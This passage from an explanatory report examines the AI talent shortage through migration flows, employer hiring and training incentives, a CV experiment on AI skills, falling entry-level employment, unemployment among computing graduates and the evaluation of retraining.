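Measurements of the fee's effects are harder to find. Interface's data end in the month of the announcement, so the fee cannot have caused the net movement to Europe that they show, and Zeki's American figure had been falling since 2022. Boston Consulting Group's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) covers a later period and reports a 19% fall in international moves by people with doctorates, with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe. But its figures include people outside AI, such as chemists and historians, and its English-speaking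 group includes several countries besides the United States.

The effects of other policies are easier to see. Interface cites a 75% rise in departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States after 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions over economic espionage. France tried to attract workers by easing a tax on employers who hire from outside the European Union, but its visas for salaried workers still fell by 15.9% in 2025. The tax cut may have prevented a larger fall.

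### Moving a shortage and shrinking it

Net flows between countries cancel out. Zeki's 2025 figures for its 21 countries add up to only 0.3, because the American gain of 26 is the sum of other countries' losses. An employer in Luxembourg who fills a job by hiring an engineer from Budapest probably creates another vacancy.

Migration increases the world's supply of AI professionals when people learn abroad what they could not have learned at home. According to Interface, about 67% of graduates from American master's courses in AI-related software subjects are not permanent residents. If visa rules keep such students away and their own universities have no places for them, the world trains fewer AI professionals, leaving fewer for any country to hire. The prospect of a foreign salary may also draw more students into the field than later emigrate, which would help explain how India's AI workforce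 grows so quickly while it loses people every year. Migration can also make better use of existing skills, since a deep learning specialist who would have maintained websites at home is more useful to everyone in a laboratory abroad.

There are no reliable figures for these gains, but the orders of magnitude are informative. The share of LinkedIn members worldwide with AI engineering skills grew by 130% between 2016 and 2024, or about 11% a year, and migration contributed to that only through the people it helped to train. In the United States and Canada together, the number of technology workers with AI skills rose by 45% in the year to mid-2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE quoted by Mortgage Professional. Net inflow was around 1% of the workforce, so nearly all of that rise must have come from people already there who learned AI skills or began to list them. A small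 rich country can fill a shortage by hiring its neighbours' workers, but for a large country, and for the world as a whole, training matters far more than visas.

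## How employers recruit, screen and train

Degrees and visas help people start careers in AI, but they learn much of the work on the job, so employers also affect how many experienced professionals there are. If every bank hired only engineers with five years' experience, new engineers could not gain that experience at a bank.

### The case against employers

*Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* (Cappelli, 2015) reviewed American employers' complaints about skills in general, years before the AI boom. In a shorter version for the economics website VoxEU, Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, points out that nearly all the evidence for a skills gap came from employers. Surveys of employers seldom defined "difficulty" in hiring. When employers gave reasons, a surprisingly large share blamed their own low pay, lack of training or failure to foresee which skills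 they would need. The jobs they found hardest to fill included labouring and truck driving, which need no degree.

Cappelli suspects that hiring has become harder because firms now fill more posts from outside and prefer people who already have jobs. Experienced workers are harder to recruit than students on a campus, and each one who moves leaves a vacancy behind. The chain of vacancies ends only when some firm hires a graduate or an unemployed engineer, or trains one of its own staff. If a share *p* of hires come from other firms, and every firm replaces the people it loses, one new post leads on average to this many vacancies:

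1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

When a firm fills a new engineering post by hiring from another firm, the other firm then has a vacancy to fill. One new post therefore leads, on average, to two vacancies in total if half of all hires come from other firms, five if 80% do and ten if 90% do. In the last case, ten firms in turn would have a post to fill, although the economy needs only one more engineer.

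Cappelli concluded that the United States had no serious skill shortage, partly because wages were not rising. That reason does not apply to AI, where the American pay premium has grown since late 2022. *Skills Gaps*, a review for the US Congress by its Congressional Research Service, also criticises the quality of employer surveys, but it reports more agreement that shortages exist in particular occupations, including some where the work is changing quickly, as it is in AI. The argument about outside hiring could still apply to AI, because it explains how employers can make a real shortage worse.

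### Why firms prefer experience

Employers have good reasons to avoid beginners. They pay a bad hire for months before they are sure of the mistake, and an inexperienced engineer can do real damage, for example by building a system that rejects loan applicants who should be approved. Skills are also hard to check. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) surveyed 400 people worldwide who hire or train technical staff, for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Of these, 35% said it was difficult to verify a candidate's technical skills. Respondents estimated that 28% of new hires leave within six months, up from 19% a year earlier.

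Among the same respondents, 93% called experience from a previous job important when screening candidates, compared with 87% for examples of project work, 76% for certificates and 74% for degrees. Bone and colleagues also found that fewer AI job advertisements now require formal education. The complaint that employers screen out good people is therefore better supported for experience requirements than for credential requirements.

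Employers also risk losing the people they train. In a hypothetical example, a firm pays a graduate $80,000 in the first year for work worth $50,000, losing $30,000. From the second year, it pays $100,000 for work worth $120,000, so it recovers the loss in a year and a half. But after the first year, a rival that trained nobody can offer the graduate $110,000 and still make $10,000 a year. If the graduate accepts, the first firm has lost $30,000. If the first firm matches the offer, it needs three more years to break even.

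Because employers compete with one another, each does better by letting others do the training, so together they train too few people. A firm could pay trainees less, say $50,000, as many trades do with apprentices, but computing graduates may have better offers. If this account is right, employers whose staff find it harder to leave, because of the location or the unusual work, will train more.

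### An experiment with invented CVs

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, tested how people who hire react to AI skills on a CV. In August and September 2025 they recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They count 921 in Britain and 729 in the United States. The other 75 may be from Germany, which the abstract also mentions.

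Each participant considered one job (office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer) and saw 10 to 15 pairs of CVs for it. In each pair, the participant chose the candidate they would rather interview, which gave 22,195 comparisons in all. The researchers wrote the CVs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and chose middling universities, so that a famous name would not sway anyone. They randomly gave one CV in the pair one of five versions of AI skill:

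- no mention of AI;
- AI skills that the candidate merely claims, with supporting details in the job history;
- an AI certificate from LinkedIn Learning;
- a certificate from a university's short online AI course;
- an AI certificate from a technology company such as IBM.

The skills suited the job. Office assistants could automate reports, which is a tier 0 skill. Software engineers could build tools on large language models or use PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, and these skills are closer to tier 1. None of the jobs was in tier 2.

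When two candidates were otherwise equal, one with a company AI certificate was chosen about 62% of the time and one with a university certificate about 61%, compared with the 50% expected if AI skills made no difference. Across jobs and versions of the comparison, the estimated gain from AI skills was about 8 to 15 percentage points, and it was largest for software engineers.

| Job | How often an equal candidate with AI skills won | Participants positive about AI skills | Participants negative |
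|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–72% | 73% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 70% | 25% |
| Graphic designer | 50–62% | 49% | 44% |

AI skills also helped candidates who started at a disadvantage. An office assistant aged about 60 won about 35% of comparisons with an equally educated 32-year-old, but a certificate in AI raised that to about half. Less-educated office assistants gained up to 25 points from a university certificate.

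Certificates added little to a bare claim. Stephany and colleagues conclude that a university certificate had a clearly larger effect than a bare claim for less-educated office assistants, but the two estimates are 1.02 and 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. Among older software engineers, the bare claim had a larger estimated effect than any certificate. Participants therefore rewarded claims that any applicant can make, which gives employers a reason to check skills. If most applicants make the same claim, the advantage will disappear.

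Participants who used AI more often valued AI skills more. Those who used AI daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills almost 75% of the time, while those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills about 50–55% of the time in every job. A firm whose recruiters rarely use AI might therefore complain of a shortage while passing over suitable people. But the researchers randomly assigned the CVs, not how often participants used AI, and frequent users may simply work for firms that need AI more.

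Stated choices are also limited because participants hired nobody and faced no consequences for a bad choice. They had to pick one candidate from each pair, so the 62% is the chance that a CV with AI skills beats one rival, not the chance that a real application leads to an interview. Because one CV's gain was always the other's loss, the result doesn't show that AI skills lead employers to interview or hire more people in total. A preference for AI skills also doesn't prove that they are scarce, since employers also prefer common traits such as punctuality.

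Sending applications to real employers would be a harder test than the CV study. Stephany and colleagues cite a field experiment by Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, in which the value of listing AI skills depended heavily on context. Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, funded the CV study, and a LinkedIn certificate was one of those tested.

### Fewer first jobs

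*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP to examine whether firms are cutting junior jobs. It compared people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do or speed up much of the work, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. It reported a 13% relative decline in employment for the more exposed group since late 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who criticise the study, quote a later version that gives 16%, and the August 2026 revision gives 19%.

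These figures are not all comparable. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same three economists' summary of the latest revision, reports that the gap on their current measure was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, which produces the 19% gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Only a little over half of that gap comes from falling employment.

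The gap for young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than losing or dismissing more, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. This fits the accusation that firms have cut junior jobs. The gap remains even without technology firms and computing occupations, so it does not mainly concern AI professionals. The number of American developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, which is closer evidence about AI professionals.

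The cause is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and other critics pointed to overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates do not explain why beginners suffered most, and they have since noted that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of it predates the spread of generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the rise in unemployment risk in exposed occupations to early 2022. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, blames a low hiring rate across all industries.

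Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to compare workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44, and exposed industries with others. By the end of 2025, the relative employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%. It had fallen by between 15% and 18% in the same industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI could have been a cause. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment seems to have held up. Beginners evidently do badly whenever firms hire less, and AI may be adding to that.

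The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts. It also cites national studies of Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment.

Managers give a more positive account. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 29% said AI had increased the number of entry-level technical jobs at their organisation in 2025, and 22% said it had reduced it. For jobs specific to AI, 63% reported an increase and 3% a reduction. These are shares of organisations rather than jobs. If ten firms add five people each and one large firm cuts 500, ten of the eleven report growth despite a net loss of 450 jobs. Organisations with 20,000 or more staff were the only size group in which more respondents said AI had reduced headcount than said it had increased it.

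Jaumotte and colleagues compared employment among workers of all ages across American local labour markets where demand for AI skills had grown by different amounts. They focused on occupations that are highly exposed to AI but gain little support from it, which make up about 30% of employment. Five years after AI skills appeared in local job advertisements, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower for each percentage point increase in the share of advertisements asking for those skills. That share rose by 0.57 percentage points, so the estimated effect is about 3.6% lower employment (6.3 × 0.57).

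The 3.6% is relative to other areas, so jobs did not necessarily fall by that much. The study found no significant effect in exposed occupations where AI supports workers, and no gain in total employment. It mentions French research in which firms that adopted AI hired more people. Both findings could be true if those firms' competitors shrank. Areas that want AI skills may therefore have growing numbers of both displaced office workers and unfilled AI posts, but the workers would need a good deal of training to fill those posts.

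### Could unemployed computing graduates fill the gap?

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes unemployment rates by degree subject once a year, most recently for 2024. Among graduates aged 22 to 27 that year, 7.0% of those with computer science degrees and 7.8% of those with computer engineering degrees were unemployed, compared with 5.6% of all recent graduates (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). The rate for all recent graduates fell from 5.7% in early 2026 to 5.2% in the third quarter, but 42.5% of those with jobs were in work that usually doesn't require a degree (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026).

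The figures by subject come from small samples. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation, calculated in *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* that the previous year's unemployment rate of 7.5% for computer engineering could be anything from 4% to 11%. The 2024 figures have the same weakness, so the difference between 7.0% and 5.6% may be partly chance. EIG also found that 90% of young computing graduates had a job in 2023, a higher share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic. Job prospects may have worsened since, but Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment this summer, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

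The number of unemployed recent computer science graduates in America is small. Judging by enrolment in four-year degrees between 2018 and 2024, at most about 50,000 people graduate in the subject each year. Six years of graduates, roughly those aged 22 to 27, would total 300,000, and an unemployment rate of 7% would leave about 21,000 of them out of work. If that rate fell to the average for all graduates, about 4,000 more would be working. Even if all 21,000 could do AI work, they would fill only about 3% of the 655,000 American AI jobs that Bain expects to go unfilled in 2027.

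Many of them could probably do tier 1 work after some months of practice, but hardly any could do tier 2 work. Employers do not seem desperate for beginners even in tier 1. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech engineering graduate who applied for about 450 jobs, mainly as an entry-level data analyst, and got 19 interviews but no offer. One case proves little, but it suggests that these employers are not short of applicants.

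Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a reason why firms might leave senior posts open and still reject graduates. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. AI cheaply reproduces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports that graduates with education relevant to language models did better than others, so what they studied still matters. But a firm that needs someone to keep an AI system running reliably wants a person who has done it before, and graduates can get that experience only if another firm takes the risk of hiring them.

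### Training existing staff

Many employers try to avoid the problem by training existing staff. In the Linux Foundation's survey, conducted in February 2026, 57% of respondents said their organisation trains existing technical staff to deal with talent gaps, 49% said it hires, and 34% said it hires junior people and trains them. Respondents could choose several answers and gave about two each on average, so the 57% is not the share that relies mainly on training. In ManpowerGroup's survey, more employers were training staff than raising pay.

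For AI work, 46% of the Linux Foundation's respondents would prioritise training, 25% consultants and 19% hiring. For cloud computing, 61% chose training. The difference makes sense, because 37% said that training can be ineffective for complex roles. The AI staff shortage seems to be easing, as 47% called their organisation understaffed in AI and machine learning, down from 59% in 2025.

The Linux Foundation sells training courses and certificates, and the head of its education business wrote the report's foreword. Its researchers advertised the survey to subscribers and members, added people from a commercial panel, and kept 400 of the 530 completed responses after quality checks. Just over half the respondents work for companies that mainly sell information technology. The sample therefore probably over-represents organisations that already believe in training.

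The report's strongest claim, made in response to the worry that trained staff leave, is that technical professionals value learning at least as highly as pay when they decide whether to stay. It bases this on a survey in which 93% of respondents rated training as effective for keeping staff and 91% rated pay as effective. The two-point difference is well within the survey's margin of error of almost five points. More importantly, the respondents were managers, not the employees who decide whether to leave.

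Measuring whether training works requires a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 employees apply for an AI course with 500 places, which the organisers allocate by lottery. A year later, 200 of those who took the course have AI jobs, as do 120 of those who missed out. The course moved 80 people into AI work, but counting only those who took it would suggest 200. Without the lottery, the true effect could be even smaller, because firms tend to send their most promising staff, who might have learned the skills anyway.

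The CV experiment has such a comparison, but it stops at the interview, and its candidates had no real skills to use in a job. It suggests that a certificate from a short course can help a less-educated applicant get noticed, but it doesn't test whether the course makes the applicant good at the work.

Jaumotte and colleagues compared 96 German local labour markets between 2019 and 2023, using regional rates of retraining and apprenticeship from 2011 to 2014. Growing demand for new skills reduced employment where few workers had been in such programmes. The effect was less harmful where more workers had taken part, but the difference was not statistically significant. The skills included many besides AI, and regions that train more people may differ in other ways, such as factory size. The result gives weak support to the idea that training protects against job losses, but it does not show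 how many retrained workers moved into AI jobs.
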